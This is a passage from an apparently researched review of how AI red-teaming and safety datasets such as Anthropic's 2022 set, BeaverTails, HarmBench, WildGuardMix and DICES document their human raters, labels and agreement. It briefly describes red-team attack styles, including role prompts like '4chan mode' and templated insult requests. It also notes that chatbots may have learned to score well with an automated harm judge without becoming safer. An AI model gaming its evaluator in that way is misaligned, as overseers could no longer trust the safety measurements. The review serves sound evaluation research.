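These counts show that papers usually report where their raters came from and how many items they labelled, and that recent papers usually also report how many raters there were. The common complaint that papers report nothing about their raters is therefore too strong. But papers usually omit whether anyone trained the raters, how well the raters knew the language, and what happened when they disagreed. Those details would help a reader guess at the raters' sensitivity and specificity, whereas knowing that the raters came from Mechanical Turk gives little indication of how many harmful answers they missed.

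The exact rates may be somewhat optimistic, because authors who mention human evaluation in an abstract probably describe it more fully than others do. The researchers compared the papers they surveyed with a random sample from the same venues. The significant differences averaged 5.2 percentage points, in no consistent direction, although a few reached 16 to 18 points.

### Quality control in dataset papers

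An earlier survey, *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023), covered only papers that introduced text datasets. Of the 591 papers it reviewed, 314 used people to label, write or check the data. Its figure for training, 18%, is almost the same as the later study's. It found agreement statistics in 52% of papers, a higher share than in the later study, as one might expect when the dataset is the paper's main product. Only 9% mentioned control questions, which are items with known answers that test whether raters are paying attention. Among papers that had to merge several labels into one, 46% did not explain clearly how they did it.

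The agreement figures that papers did publish were often weak evidence. Klie and colleagues collected 288 of them and found no confidence intervals. Ninety-one were calculated on a subset of the data. The median subset had 200 items, and 26 had 100 or fewer. With 100 items, as in the earlier worked example of two raters, the interval can cover more than half the range from 0 to 1. About half the time, authors did not explain what the number meant. Some described values below 0.3 as reasonable.

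Fewer papers, 18%, estimated how many of their final labels were wrong. The survey's best example of a misleading estimate is TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations. Its makers inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Another team later checked every item and found an error rate of 23.9%. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the margin for 300 items is only about three points either way. The two teams must have differed in what they counted as an error or in how carefully they looked. An error rate for a harmfulness dataset therefore means little unless the paper also describes who checked the labels and by what standard.

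Klie and colleagues rated quality management as "subpar" in about 30% of the papers, meaning that those papers reported no agreement, validation, inspection or other checks beyond merging several labels. They criticise other papers' agreement figures but acknowledge that they have none for their own survey, because one person coded all the papers. They also expect their results to be too favourable, because their sample leaned towards popular datasets from leading conferences.

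### What authors said when asked

All these counts measure what papers report, and projects may have done work that their papers don't mention. Klie and colleagues assume that many more projects trained their raters than said so, especially those that hired contractors. The way to find out is to ask the authors, as Belz, Thomson and colleagues did while looking for human evaluations to repeat (*Missing Information, Unresponsive Authors, Experimental Flaws*, 2023).

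The survey team started with 177 papers from 2018 to 2022 and narrowed them to 116 that contained a suitable human evaluation. The type of rater was unclear in 37 of the 116, and the number of raters was unclear in 59. Fewer than 5% of the evaluations could be repeated from public information alone. The team then emailed each paper's authors, and 39% replied. The most common reason authors could not help was that they had moved on, usually from a post as a graduate student, and nobody had kept the files. Some authors at companies could not share details for business reasons. After several rounds of questions, the team had complete descriptions of 20 experiments from 15 papers, 13% of the 116.

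Among the 28 experiments whose authors gave substantial help, the team confirmed that 24 had no explicit training sessions and could not tell whether the other four did. Only one experiment included a practice session. When these papers didn't mention training, it was mostly because none had taken place, though the sample is small and limited to cooperative authors. But the papers also left out other steps that had taken place, and the team sometimes learned by chance of ones that nobody could have guessed from the paper.

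Some broad facts also changed when Belz and colleagues asked the original authors about them. Several papers had described their raters as experts, but the authors explained that these were graduate students or colleagues. Belz and colleagues took the lenient approach of accepting the label if the authors insisted on it. In a red-teaming paper, "expert" could mean a virologist or a doctoral student in computer science, and a count of papers that "report expertise" would not distinguish between them.

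When the team prepared to repeat six of the experiments, they found flaws in five. These included evaluations that were supposed to show items in random order but did not. In another case, the experimenters barred raters who failed an attention check from further work but kept their earlier ratings. One experiment settled disagreements by choosing a preferred rater. Readers could not have found most of these problems in the published papers, so even a paper that reports every detail in the table above might have flaws that readers cannot see. Releasing the individual ratings and the code that processed them would expose more of these flaws.

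The study excluded evaluations that used highly specialised raters, such as doctors, or that would cost more than $2,000 to repeat. This limits its relevance to red teaming, because tests in which biologists or weapons experts attack a model would probably have been excluded on both grounds.

### Model evaluations report less

Kunilovskaya and colleagues also compared tasks by purpose. Some produced a dataset for others to use, while others evaluated the output of a model. To compare them, the researchers gave every task a score:

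reportage score = number of applicable details reported / number of applicable details

Ten details, including training and pay, apply to every task. The researchers leave out others where they are irrelevant, such as agreement when there is only one rater, and add five personal characteristics for subjective topics like hate speech. If 14 details apply to a task and its paper reports seven of them, the task scores 0.5. All details count equally, so stating that raters were paid raises the score as much as explaining how they were trained.

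Dataset tasks scored higher than model evaluations throughout the period. In a separate regression that controlled for year, dataset tasks were significantly more likely to come with at least one of four things: training, filtering, a way of resolving disagreements, or an agreement statistic. The purpose of the task predicted this much better than the year of publication.

One likely reason is that labels are the main contribution of a dataset paper, so reviewers examine them, while the human evaluation in a paper about a new model may fill one table near the end. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also suggest that authors sometimes rate the outputs themselves without saying so. The regression did not adjust for topic, conference or the number of raters, so these may explain part of the difference. If the same pattern holds in safety research, it affects the most important claims, because a paper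 that compares two models' attack success rates is a model evaluation.

### Whether checklists change reporting

In 2022 the ACL's conferences introduced a checklist that authors fill in when they submit a paper. According to ACL Rolling Review, which runs the peer review, it addresses research ethics, societal impact and reproducibility. Kunilovskaya and colleagues tested whether reporting improved afterwards with an interrupted time-series analysis, a method for judging a change that affects everyone at once. They fitted this equation to the reportage scores:

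score = a + b × time + c × after + d × (time × after)

The variable "after" is 0 before 2022 and 1 from 2022 on. With time counted in years from 2022, b is the yearly improvement before the checklist, c is any sudden jump when it was introduced, and d is the change in the yearly improvement afterwards. Extending the earlier trend past 2022 gives an estimate of what would have happened without the checklist.

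Scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, made a small jump in 2022, and then rose more slowly than before. The researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement.

This does not prove that the checklist failed. The method cannot separate the checklist's effect from that of anything else that changed in 2022, because there was no comparison group of similar conferences without one. The ACL's conferences were changing their review system at about the same time, and they did not all adopt the checklist on the same date. The checklist was largely based on one that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had introduced in 2021, so some authors may have changed their habits early. The estimate of what would have happened without the checklist also extends a straight line fitted to only four years of data, and a score with a maximum of 1 cannot keep rising in a straight line.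 Growth could have slowed after 2022 because the easy improvements were running out.

Scores for dataset tasks and model evaluations levelled off at about the same time. The researchers therefore ruled out the possibility that the average levelled off only because model evaluations, which tend to report less, became much more common after 2022.

An average can also hide differences in how the reporting of each detail changed. Between the two periods, the share of tasks with usable guidelines doubled, and the share that stated whether raters were paid rose from 37% to 63%. Reporting of how disagreements were resolved barely changed, and reporting of filtering fell. That fall may partly reflect the decline of crowdsourcing, from 47% of tasks to 25%, since filtering is mostly a precaution against careless crowdworkers. The figures don't show what caused the gains.

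An older checklist introduced in 2020 produced similar evidence. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 completed forms from four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Reporting was higher on eight of ten items, most of them about computing and experimental settings, than in 50 papers from 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. It hardly changed from one conference to the next. The comparison favours the checklist because authors filled in the forms themselves. At NeurIPS in 2019, 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code, but the figure fell to 27.7% when reviewers checked.

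That checklist had a single item on data collection, which covered both instructions to raters and quality control. About 44% of submissions collected new data, and their authors acknowledged that 14.1% of those, about 650 papers, did not describe how. An author who described the instructions but not the quality control could presumably still tick "yes". Magnusson and colleagues recommend asking about each practice separately and publishing the completed forms, which conferences originally kept private. Some are now public, such as the one attached to *Evolving Stances on Reproducibility* (Thomson, Reiter and colleagues, 2025), so readers can compare an author's answers with the paper.

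### How far the counts apply to safety data

Few counts cover safety data alone. Exceptions include a review of 76 red-teaming papers and some scoring of company reports, both discussed later. The closest category in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study is subjective and social language, which includes toxicity and bias along with humour and sentiment. Overall, papers in this category did not describe their raters more fully than other papers did, although raters' backgrounds can affect these labels. They mentioned training for 20% of tasks, against 18% elsewhere, and were more likely to leave out the raters' expertise. They mentioned native speakers slightly more often, and they more often reported quality control when crowdworkers were used (72% of cases against 62.5%).

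Röttger and colleagues reviewed 144 safety datasets, including how each was made. They avoided judging quality and give no figures on how many datasets describe their raters. But the way a dataset was made affects which omissions matter. People wrote 70 of the datasets by hand, and in most cases they also wrote the accompanying paper. Readers therefore know their names, but not necessarily whether the writers knew enough about explosives or fraud to write a realistic request.

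Another 26 datasets came from templates, which are sentences with gaps that a program fills with different words. One dataset combined 26 templates with about 600 descriptions of people to produce about 460,000 test cases, so the wording of a few sentences affects every result. Of the 102 datasets released since 2023, 21 consist entirely of language model output, most often from a version of GPT-3.5. These 21 have no red teamers to describe, so a useful record would instead include the model's name, its instructions, and whether a person checked the output.

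Reuse is also becoming more common. In 2023, 10 of 43 new datasets took some or all of their content from older ones, and in 2024, 34 of 59 did. A complete account of such a dataset depends on the records for those older datasets.

Röttger and colleagues also looked at 29 leading models, as ranked by a public leaderboard in July 2024. Developers had published safety results for 16 of them, and for 11 of those they had used undisclosed private test data. Outsiders have no dataset paper to examine for those tests, so surveys of published papers cannot show what the documentation leaves out.

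## What well-known red-team datasets record, and what reuse removes

Surveys show how often papers omit information about raters, but not how the omission affects a particular dataset. Anthropic's 2022 red-team dataset is a useful case because its makers published an unusual amount about their red teamers, including a frank list of weaknesses. Other datasets have since copied from it, mostly without that information.

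### How Anthropic collected its attacks

Between November 2021 and June 2022, Anthropic paid 324 crowdworkers in the United States to hold conversations with its chatbots and "make the AI behave badly". It recruited 307 of them on Mechanical Turk and 17 on Upwork. Before each conversation, the red teamer wrote a short description of the planned attack. After each message, the chatbot gave two replies, and the red teamer picked the more harmful one. At the end, the red teamer rated the attack's success from 0 to 4.

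Ganguli and colleagues chose not to define "harmful" and let each red teamer decide, which makes the ratings descriptive annotation. The 35% success rate therefore reflects each red teamer's own standard. The rate is also weighted toward a single chatbot with light safety measures, which received 17,739 of the 38,961 attacks (46%) because Anthropic needed those conversations as training data.

Only 115 of the 324 red teamers who contributed to Anthropic's dataset answered a demographic survey. About four-fifths of the respondents were white, and about two-thirds had a college degree, twice the national share. None was under 25. Anthropic collected the survey answers anonymously, so nobody can link them to the attacks to find out, for example, whether older workers attacked differently. About 50 people wrote 80% of the attacks, so most of the dataset may come from the 209 people who did not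 answer the survey.

Ganguli and colleagues did not know what expertise the red teamers had. Some asked the chatbot how to build a bomb or make methamphetamine, then rated how well the attack had worked. The researchers concede that judging such answers takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry, which these workers may not have had. They suggest bringing in specialist organisations, or letting red teamers flag the attacks that only an expert could evaluate.

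The red teamers' habits and limits also affected what the dataset covers. Workers on Mechanical Turk earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for each set of five conversations, which rewarded speed. Some reused a template, such as a request for a word that insults a given group and begins with a given letter, and kept changing the group and the letter. None of the attacks tried to get malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. In informal tests, Anthropic staff got one model to produce offensive text by asking it to enter "4chan mode", but the released dataset contains no successful attacks of that type.

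Anthropic also told red teamers to choose only topics they could tolerate. This was considerate, but it probably affected the mix of attacks. In a sample of 1,000 attacks, child abuse, self-harm and terrorism were among the less common topics, while discrimination and hate speech were among the most common. A topic may have few attacks only because people did not want to write about it, so a low count is weak evidence of how safe the model is on that topic.

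### Whether other people agreed with the attackers

To check the self-ratings, Anthropic had three reviewers rate a random sample of 500 attacks on each of two models, using the same scale. Fleiss' kappa among the attacker and the three reviewers was 0.32. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, counting a 3 or 4 as success, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker.

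Part of the first increase comes from the statistic, Fleiss' kappa, which is harsh on a five-point scale because it treats a 3 and a 4 as being as serious a disagreement as a 0 and a 4. The second increase suggests that the reviewers judged success somewhat differently from the attackers, who knew what they had been trying to achieve. Ganguli and colleagues describe the agreement as "poor to fair".

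Even the agreement score of 0.55 may be too high. The reviewers all came from Upwork, and Anthropic gave them a shared chat channel where they could ask questions and swap examples. Anthropic did this to support people doing unpleasant work, but reviewers who discuss examples are likely to agree more than reviewers who work separately.

The dataset's most important result depends on the scores of an automated judge. Ganguli and colleagues compared four types of chatbot at three sizes and found that those trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards a model for responses people prefer, were harder to attack at larger sizes. The red teamers' own ratings show no clear trend with size.

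The automated judge was a model trained on the red teamers' choices between pairs of replies. Anthropic then trained the RLHF chatbots to score well with it, as the researchers acknowledge. Larger chatbots may have become safer in ways that a five-point self-rating was too crude to detect, or they may just have become better at scoring well with the judge. New raters could help settle this by reading the public transcripts. A second result is better supported. Chatbots that wrote 16 replies and offered only the two that the judge scored as least harmful were the hardest to attack by both measures, although Ganguli and colleagues thought this was partly because they were evasive.

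The researchers checked whether prolific or talented red teamers had driven the results by fitting a regression with a separate baseline for each red teamer. The regression also included the red teamer's platform, the harmfulness of the planned attack, and the model's size and safety method. The main results held, but the regression assumes that a skilled attacker has the same advantage against every model, and it cannot correct for attacks that nobody thought of trying.

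### What the public files contain

The paper comes with a datasheet, a set of standard questions and answers about a dataset's origin and uses. According to the datasheet, each released attack includes:

- the transcript, and the automated judge's lowest score for any of the chatbot's replies
- the model's size and type
- the red teamer's own rating of success
- the description of the planned attack, and the judge's score for it
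- an anonymous identifier for the red teamer, and whether the person came from Upwork
- topic tags, for the 1,000 attacks that reviewers read

An outsider can use the identifiers to repeat the researchers' check for prolific red teamers, or to replace the assumed correlation in the earlier design-effect calculation with a measured one. They can also use the attackers' individual ratings to try a different threshold for a successful attack.

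The list omits the reviewers' ratings of success, so outsiders cannot recompute the three kappas or find out whether the reviewers judged more or fewer attacks successful than the attackers did. Anthropic also kept the automated judge private, so nobody else can use it to score a new model. The company removed every conversation that a filter flagged for possible personal information. The identifiers run from 0 to 318, which makes 319 people instead of 324, possibly because of the filter.

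### BeaverTails

A group at Peking University made BeaverTails by collecting questions from existing red-team datasets, having the small language model Alpaca-7B answer them, and paying people to judge the results. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes these raters in much more detail than Anthropic described its own. About 70 people, all of whom had passed a college English test, worked on the project full time through the Chinese company AIJet Data. The group selected them from about 200 candidates by requiring a score of at least 90% on a test based on the researchers' own answers.

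The project used prescriptive annotation and published its guidelines, so readers can see the rules and dispute them. For example, the guidelines class strong subjective opinions on political topics as unsafe. They class a false answer as safe if the error has no bearing on personal safety, law or morality, and give the example of a chatbot that describes a presidential election in Ukraine when asked what happened on January 6th.

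AIJet's own staff reviewed each batch of labels. The researchers then checked at least 10% of the batch and accepted it only if they agreed with at least 90% of the labels they checked. They rejected every batch in the first two weeks. The raters and researchers disagreed about whether a wrong answer counts as harmful, and about how a chatbot should discuss subjects such as gun control. Agreement rose from 60–70% to about 90% over two months, partly because the researchers replaced one broad question about harm with 14 narrower ones.

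The dataset has two versions. In the smaller one, a single rater labelled each of the 30,207 question-and-answer pairs, so disagreement between raters can't be measured. The larger one has 333,963 entries but only 99,734 distinct pairs, each rated by an average of 3.34 people. Raters agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a pair was safe, and 60.91% of the time on which of two answers to the same question was less harmful.

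Ji and colleagues report these agreement rates as raw percentages. About 55% of the labels in the larger version are "unsafe", so chance agreement on safety is about 51%, and 81.68% corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.63. For the comparisons, chance agreement is about 50%, and 60.91% corresponds to a kappa of only about 0.22. Agreement on the hardest comparisons was probably lower still, because raters had to rank any answer already labelled safe above any labelled unsafe.

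The 81.68% agreement is about what we would expect given the quality control. Suppose that two raters each match the researchers' answer 90% of the time and make independent mistakes. They will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the pairs. If the raters of the smaller version did equally well, about one in ten of its labels contradicts the researchers' standard. This calculation doesn't show whether the standard was right. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had similar cultural backgrounds, and that requiring complete agreement would have risked adding more of the researchers' own biases.

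The paper's abstract describes the comparisons as "expert" data. The raters had experience labelling text, but none of their listed qualifications relates to drugs, weapons or crime, which were among the subjects they judged.

### Datasets that researchers and language models wrote

Other well-known datasets did not use a crowd of red teamers. AdvBench, released in 2023 with an automated attack method, contains 520 harmful requests and the 500 strings mentioned earlier. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues classify both its prompts and its labels as AI-generated.

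Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) built *HarmBench* to make attacks comparable. They found at least nine ways of evaluating attacks in earlier papers. When responses were judged by keyword matching, changing only the maximum response length could shift the success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench fixes that length and supplies 510 harmful requests and a classifier to judge the responses.

HarmBench's definition of harm came mostly from AI companies. Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI. Several of the researchers then used the summary to write requests that they thought would break the law or widely held norms. They describe these as things that "most reasonable people" would not want a public chatbot to do, but the judgement was their own. They modelled 200 of the requests on earlier collections, including AdvBench. If an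 attack does well on AdvBench, also doing well on HarmBench therefore adds less support than doing well on an unrelated dataset would.

Before relying on HarmBench's classifier, the researchers checked that it could handle responses that begin with a refusal and then comply, harmless paragraphs chosen at random, and harmful responses unrelated to the request. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) says the classifier approximates human judgements, with agreement comparable to GPT-4's. An auditor needs to know who made those judgements to interpret the comparison.

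WildGuardMix, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a larger dataset for training and testing guardrail models. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that three human raters independently judged each of the 1,725 prompts and responses in the test portion. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.72 on whether the model had refused, 0.55 on whether the prompt was harmful, and only 0.50 on whether the response was harmful, the judgment that matters most for an attack success rate.

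Rao and colleagues took the majority label and dropped items on which no two raters agreed. Such disagreement was possible because raters could answer "unsure". The team then ran GPT-4 on the test set and reread the items where it differed from the raters. This can catch raters' careless mistakes, but not mistakes that GPT-4 shares with them. Any corrections can also only move labels closer to GPT-4's, which is awkward because the team uses the same test to compare its own guardrail with GPT-4. Dropping the disputed items probably also makes the test easier for every model.

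GPT-4 also labelled much of the training portion. In an audit of 500 items, its labels matched the raters' majority vote for 92% of prompts and 95% of refusals, but only 82% of harmful-response judgements. Rao and colleagues say this confirms that the labels are high quality. However, 82% is a weak result for response harm, although the raters agreed only modestly with each other on that question, so some of the mismatches may be their mistakes.

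*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024) describes the Aya Red-teaming dataset, for which paid native speakers wrote prompts in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino. They translated their prompts into English and labelled the harm as "global" if people everywhere would recognise it, or "local" if understanding it takes cultural or historical knowledge. The "local" labels may be more trustworthy than the "global" ones, because native speakers are well placed to recognise a slur that a translator would miss, but less obviously qualified to say what people in the rest of the world recognise as harmful.

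| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Who judged harm | What is known of their expertise | Agreement | Quality control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2022 | 324 US crowdworkers | The attackers; three reviewers on a sample of 1,000 | Unknown, as the researchers admit | Kappa 0.32 to 0.55 | Reviewers reread about 3% of attacks |
| BeaverTails, small version | Earlier red teamers | One rater per pair | College education, English, a screening test | Not measurable | Batch checks by the contractor and researchers |
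| BeaverTails, large version | Earlier red teamers | 3.34 raters per pair on average | As above | 81.68% on safety, 60.91% on comparisons | As above |
| AdvBench | A language model | A language model | Does not apply | Does not apply | Users report near-duplicates |
| HarmBench | Several of its authors | A classifier | AI researchers wrote the requests | Classifier comparable to GPT-4 | Tests on three kinds of misleading response |
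| WildGuardMix, test portion | Mostly GPT-4 and other programs | Three raters per item | Main text refers readers to an appendix | Kappa 0.50 to 0.72 | Majority vote, then a check against GPT-4 |
| Aya Red-teaming | Paid native speakers of eight languages | The same native speakers | Native command of the language | The writers label their own prompts | Written guidelines |

No dataset in the table is best in every respect. BeaverTails has the most thorough quality control but reports only raw agreement. Anthropic's dataset has low agreement and no quality threshold, but it is the easiest to reanalyse because it identifies each contributor.

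### What reusers inherit

Most red-teaming papers take their idea of harm from someone else. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers from conferences on AI, language processing and human-computer interaction. Only five developed their own definition of harmfulness, and 23 gave none. Another 23 adopted a definition from earlier work, and 18 let the model that judged the responses determine what was harmful. Some papers did more than one of these. Fifty-three reused an existing list of risks, and AdvBench was the dataset they reused most often.

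Only 13 of the 76 papers used human annotation, so for most of them the usual questions about raters apply to an earlier dataset or to a classifier's training data. Wan and colleagues have no agreement statistic to support these counts, because one person coded each paper before the two coders checked the results together.

Of the 22 people Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed, ten had reused datasets. Some said little else was available at the time. One chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which allowed a fair comparison with their results. That is a sensible reason, but it means a dataset can become standard without anyone checking it again.

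Filtering can add a second definition of harm to the inherited one. One interviewee ran user conversations through OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts, then kept only those whose responses were flagged as harmful by Llama Guard, a guardrail model from Meta. His final dataset therefore contains only what both programs flag as harm. If neither program flags some type of harm, the dataset will have no examples of it, and models will appear to handle it safely. Another interviewee scored responses with a classifier built from Bot Adversarial Dialogue, an older dataset of attacks on chatbots, and said he had inherited its definition of toxicity.

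People who make their own datasets have to make similar choices. One team collected social stigmas from papers and by asking people, then kept those that seemed reasonable to the team and to people living in the United States. Unlike a team reusing someone else's dataset, this team could describe the choice because it had made it. None of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science, although one said that judging instructions for making poison gas takes a professional.

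Some interviewees found faults in the data they reused. The one who removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench must have removed the whole category, since HarmBench has exactly 100 of them. They make up a quarter of its text-only requests, so his results are not comparable with other scores reported under the same name. Another said BeaverTails had more than 100 labelled harmful actions, but most of the sentences reworded the same few. A third made the same complaint about AdvBench.

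Near-duplicates reduce the effective sample size, just as shared templates do. They also give extra weight to whichever harms the writers repeated most often.

These interviews cannot show how common such faults are, because Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited people in order of how popular their datasets and papers were, and 22 of the 76 agreed to take part. Later relabeling of these datasets gives better estimates of the error rates.

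### One question's journey

Suppose that a Mechanical Turk worker opened a conversation in early 2022 by asking a chatbot how to steal from a shop. If BeaverTails reused the question, a reader could learn less about its author at each stage:

| Stage | What a reader can learn about the red teamer | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic collects the attack | Platform, planned attack, own rating of success | Any link to the demographic survey |
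| Anthropic releases the dataset | The same, plus an identifier that connects the person's attacks | The reviewers' ratings of success |
| BeaverTails takes the opening question | The name of the source dataset | The identifier, the plan, the rating and the rest of the conversation |
| Another project reuses BeaverTails | Only what its authors repeat from the BeaverTails paper | The source dataset, unless they mention it |

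Most of the information disappears at the third stage. Ji and colleagues wanted single questions that Alpaca-7B could answer, so they kept only the first question of each conversation. An attack that worked through four turns of patient persuasion was reduced to its opening line. They also added context to questions that seemed too short or incomplete, so the wording of those questions is no longer entirely the red teamer's.

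BeaverTails has new labels, and the paper describes the people who made them, but its description of the red teamers is misleading. It calls the questions "meticulously crafted by Ganguli et al.", when crowdworkers wrote them, some from templates to save time. A reader who knows only the BeaverTails paper would have no reason to expect repetitive questions. The interviewee who found so many rewordings may have been seeing questions written from those templates, though different people having the same idea would also produce similar questions.

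By the fourth stage, even specialists can lose track of what a dataset was based on. In a table comparing well-known datasets, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues list the basis of BeaverTails as OpenAI jailbreak prompts and community red teaming, but the BeaverTails paper names Anthropic's dataset and a Chinese collection called Safety-Prompts.

An auditor can recover some of the lost information by searching Anthropic's files for questions that Ji and colleagues left unchanged. Each match would include the red teamer's identifier, planned attack and rating. This would show whether the 50 most prolific workers also dominate BeaverTails. The search would not work for questions that the researchers expanded, and it would be unnecessary if BeaverTails had kept the original identifier in an extra column.

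The same crowdworkers also appear in WildGuardMix. Rao and colleagues added 9,491 human-written prompts from older datasets, including Anthropic's, and considered it unnecessary to filter or audit them. Some of Anthropic's prompts were also in two intermediate datasets. If someone trains a guardrail model on WildGuardMix and tests it on BeaverTails, the training and test questions may therefore come from some of the same people. A good result would then partly show that the model had learned to recognise the habits of a few dozen Americans in 2022, and an auditor could not tell how much without tracing the questions back to their writers.

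## Experiments that vary who the raters are

The people who judge the results of attacks may shape a dataset's labels, just as a few dozen Americans can shape the attacks themselves. The simplest test is to have many people of known background rate the same items. Researchers can't assign someone a race or a country at random, so a gap between two groups could come from other differences between them, including how the project recruited them. These studies are still the best evidence of what readers miss when a dataset doesn't describe its raters.

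### The DICES conversations

DICES (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety) is a public dataset from researchers at Google. It contains 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. Raters judged the chatbot's last reply in each. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes its two parts.

In the smaller part, all 123 raters lived in the United States, and each rated all 350 conversations. The team aimed for equal numbers of raters in 12 groups, one for each combination of three age bands and four racial or ethnic groups. For each conversation, raters answered 16 safety questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations such as endorsing a brand. If a rater answered "yes" to any question, the conversation counted as unsafe for that rater. This definition is broad because it treats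 a chatbot that took a political side the same as one that helped someone commit violence.

The final pool was less balanced than planned. The team removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women for poor work, such as rushing. Nearly half of the remaining 104 raters were from Generation Z. A safety expert also labelled every conversation and disagreed with the crowd's majority on 34% of them, usually because only the expert considered the conversation unsafe.

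The group with the highest internal agreement depends on the statistic. Latino raters had the highest chance-corrected agreement, but white raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. This may be because white raters used one label more often, which raises raw agreement but not chance-corrected agreement.

The larger part has 990 conversations and raters from the United States and India. Aroyo and colleagues collected its ratings twice, four months apart, with 96 raters each time. Of the 19 people who took part in both rounds, 11 contradicted themselves at least ten times. Ten contradictions is few, since each rater answered roughly 10,000 questions per round. But one person had 3,199, which a single round of ratings would not have exposed.

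In the second round, raters in the United States agreed with one another more than raters in India did. Based on the published distances, a typical pair of US raters gave different answers to about one of 24 questions, and a typical Indian pair to about 2.3. Agreement also varied between the two platforms the team used to recruit raters. Pairs of Indian men from one platform gave different answers to about two questions, and pairs from the other to more than four. The groups were small, and the overall difference between platforms was not statistically significant. Still, some of the apparent difference between countries may come from how the project recruited its raters, which is one reason to report the recruitment channel as well as the country.

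### Separating groups from individuals

Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, analysed both parts of DICES together, with 252 raters and about 101,000 judgements. The ratings are clustered by person, as attacks are when a few red teamers write many of them. In the smaller part, 23 Black raters produced 8,050 ratings. An ordinary regression would treat these as independent observations, so two or three unusually strict raters could make the whole group look strict.

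A multilevel model avoids this by giving every rater and every conversation an adjustment of its own. Homan and colleagues built theirs in steps, scoring "safe" as 0, "unsure" as 1 and "unsafe" as 2. Leaving out a technical step that turns a continuous score into these three categories, the first model is:

rating = baseline + conversation offset + rater offset + error

Each conversation's offset measures how alarming raters in general found it. Each rater's offset measures how strict that rater was across all the conversations they judged. The model assumes that each kind of offset follows a bell curve centered on zero, and estimates the width of each curve.

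The second model adds the raters' backgrounds and the round of data collection:

rating = baseline + race + gender + age + education + round + conversation offset + rater offset + error

In this model, a Black rater might be strict because of a group effect, a personal offset or both. The model separates the two by comparing that rater with the other Black raters. If most of them are stricter than average, the estimated group effect rises. If only a few are, the model attributes the difference to their personal offsets. The precision of the estimate therefore depends on how many people are in the group, and collecting more ratings from the same 23 people would narrow its margin of error only slightly.

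The third model multiplies race by each of the other characteristics, so that, for example, the gap between men and women can vary between South Asian and white raters. Another version uses only conversations that experts had graded for severity, and allows for differences in how strongly each rater reacts to severe ones.

Race alone made no clear difference once the model held the other characteristics constant. Gender alone probably made some difference, but the model put the chance of a large difference at only 38%. Race and gender mattered more in combination. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. Indigenous raters called 20% of benign conversations unsafe and 53% of extreme ones, a rise of 33 points, compared with 11 points for white raters.

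The results for small groups are uncertain, and only ten raters were Indigenous. Homan and colleagues call it "staggering" that Indigenous raters without a college education were 3.12 times as likely as white raters to report unsafe content, but the 95% interval runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes no difference. They also contradict themselves about age. In one passage they associate each older generation with 35% fewer "safe" ratings, but in their discussion they say younger raters were more likely to choose "unsafe".

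Adding demographics and the round of collection barely improved the model's fit. The model explained 58.8% of the variation in ratings with only the two kinds of offset, and 60.4% with these additions. The personal offsets already captured most of what demographics could explain. Demographics and round alone explained about 28% of the variation, but that figure can't be credited to demographics, because the round had the largest effect and the third round used more harmful conversations.

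### One conversation, two majority labels

Averages like these can hide large gaps on particular items. Homan and colleagues open their paper with a conversation in which someone suggests looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully promises to be there when the person returns. Of the 104 raters, 61 called the conversation unsafe, 35 called it safe and the rest were unsure. The share who called it unsafe was 36% among white raters and 70% among Black raters.

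Suppose that a project draws all its raters from these two groups. The expected share of "unsafe" votes is

share unsafe = white share × 36% + Black share × 70%

If the pool is 80% white and 20% Black, 42.8% of the ratings are "unsafe" (28.8% + 14%), so the majority label is "safe". If the pool is divided equally, 53% are "unsafe" (18% + 35%), and so is the majority label. The label changes when Black raters make up about 41% of the pool, even though the chatbot is the same. A reader who doesn't know the raters' race can't tell which label a different pool would have produced. An 80–20 split is realistic. About four-fifths of the crowdworkers who answered the survey for Anthropic's 2022 dataset were white, though the others were not all Black.

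How reliably the label changes depends on the number of raters. With 101 raters drawn at random, a panel from the first pool would label the conversation "unsafe" about 7% of the time, and a panel from the second about 73%. With three raters, the figures are 39% and 54%. In the small panels that most projects use, this conversation's label therefore depends more on which raters happen to be drawn than on the composition of the pool. Across thousands of items, these chance differences tend to cancel out, but the effect of a skewed pool remains.

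The example also rests on few raters. It compares 9 of 25 white raters with 16 of 23 Black raters, so the 95% interval for the gap runs from about 7 to 60 percentage points. Homan and colleagues chose it as an illustration, presumably because the gap was striking. Their main models cannot reproduce it, because they give race the same effect on every conversation of a given severity or round. The researchers mention that such a model could let the effect of race vary by conversation, but none of the models they report does.

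### Images, and harm to whom

A study of AI-generated images gives a better idea of how often the makeup of a rater pool matters. A team at Google took about 1,000 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler, a public red-teaming contest. It recruited about 630 people in 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each person rated about 50 images on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful). The team published several papers about these ratings, so the papers' findings don't independently confirm one another.

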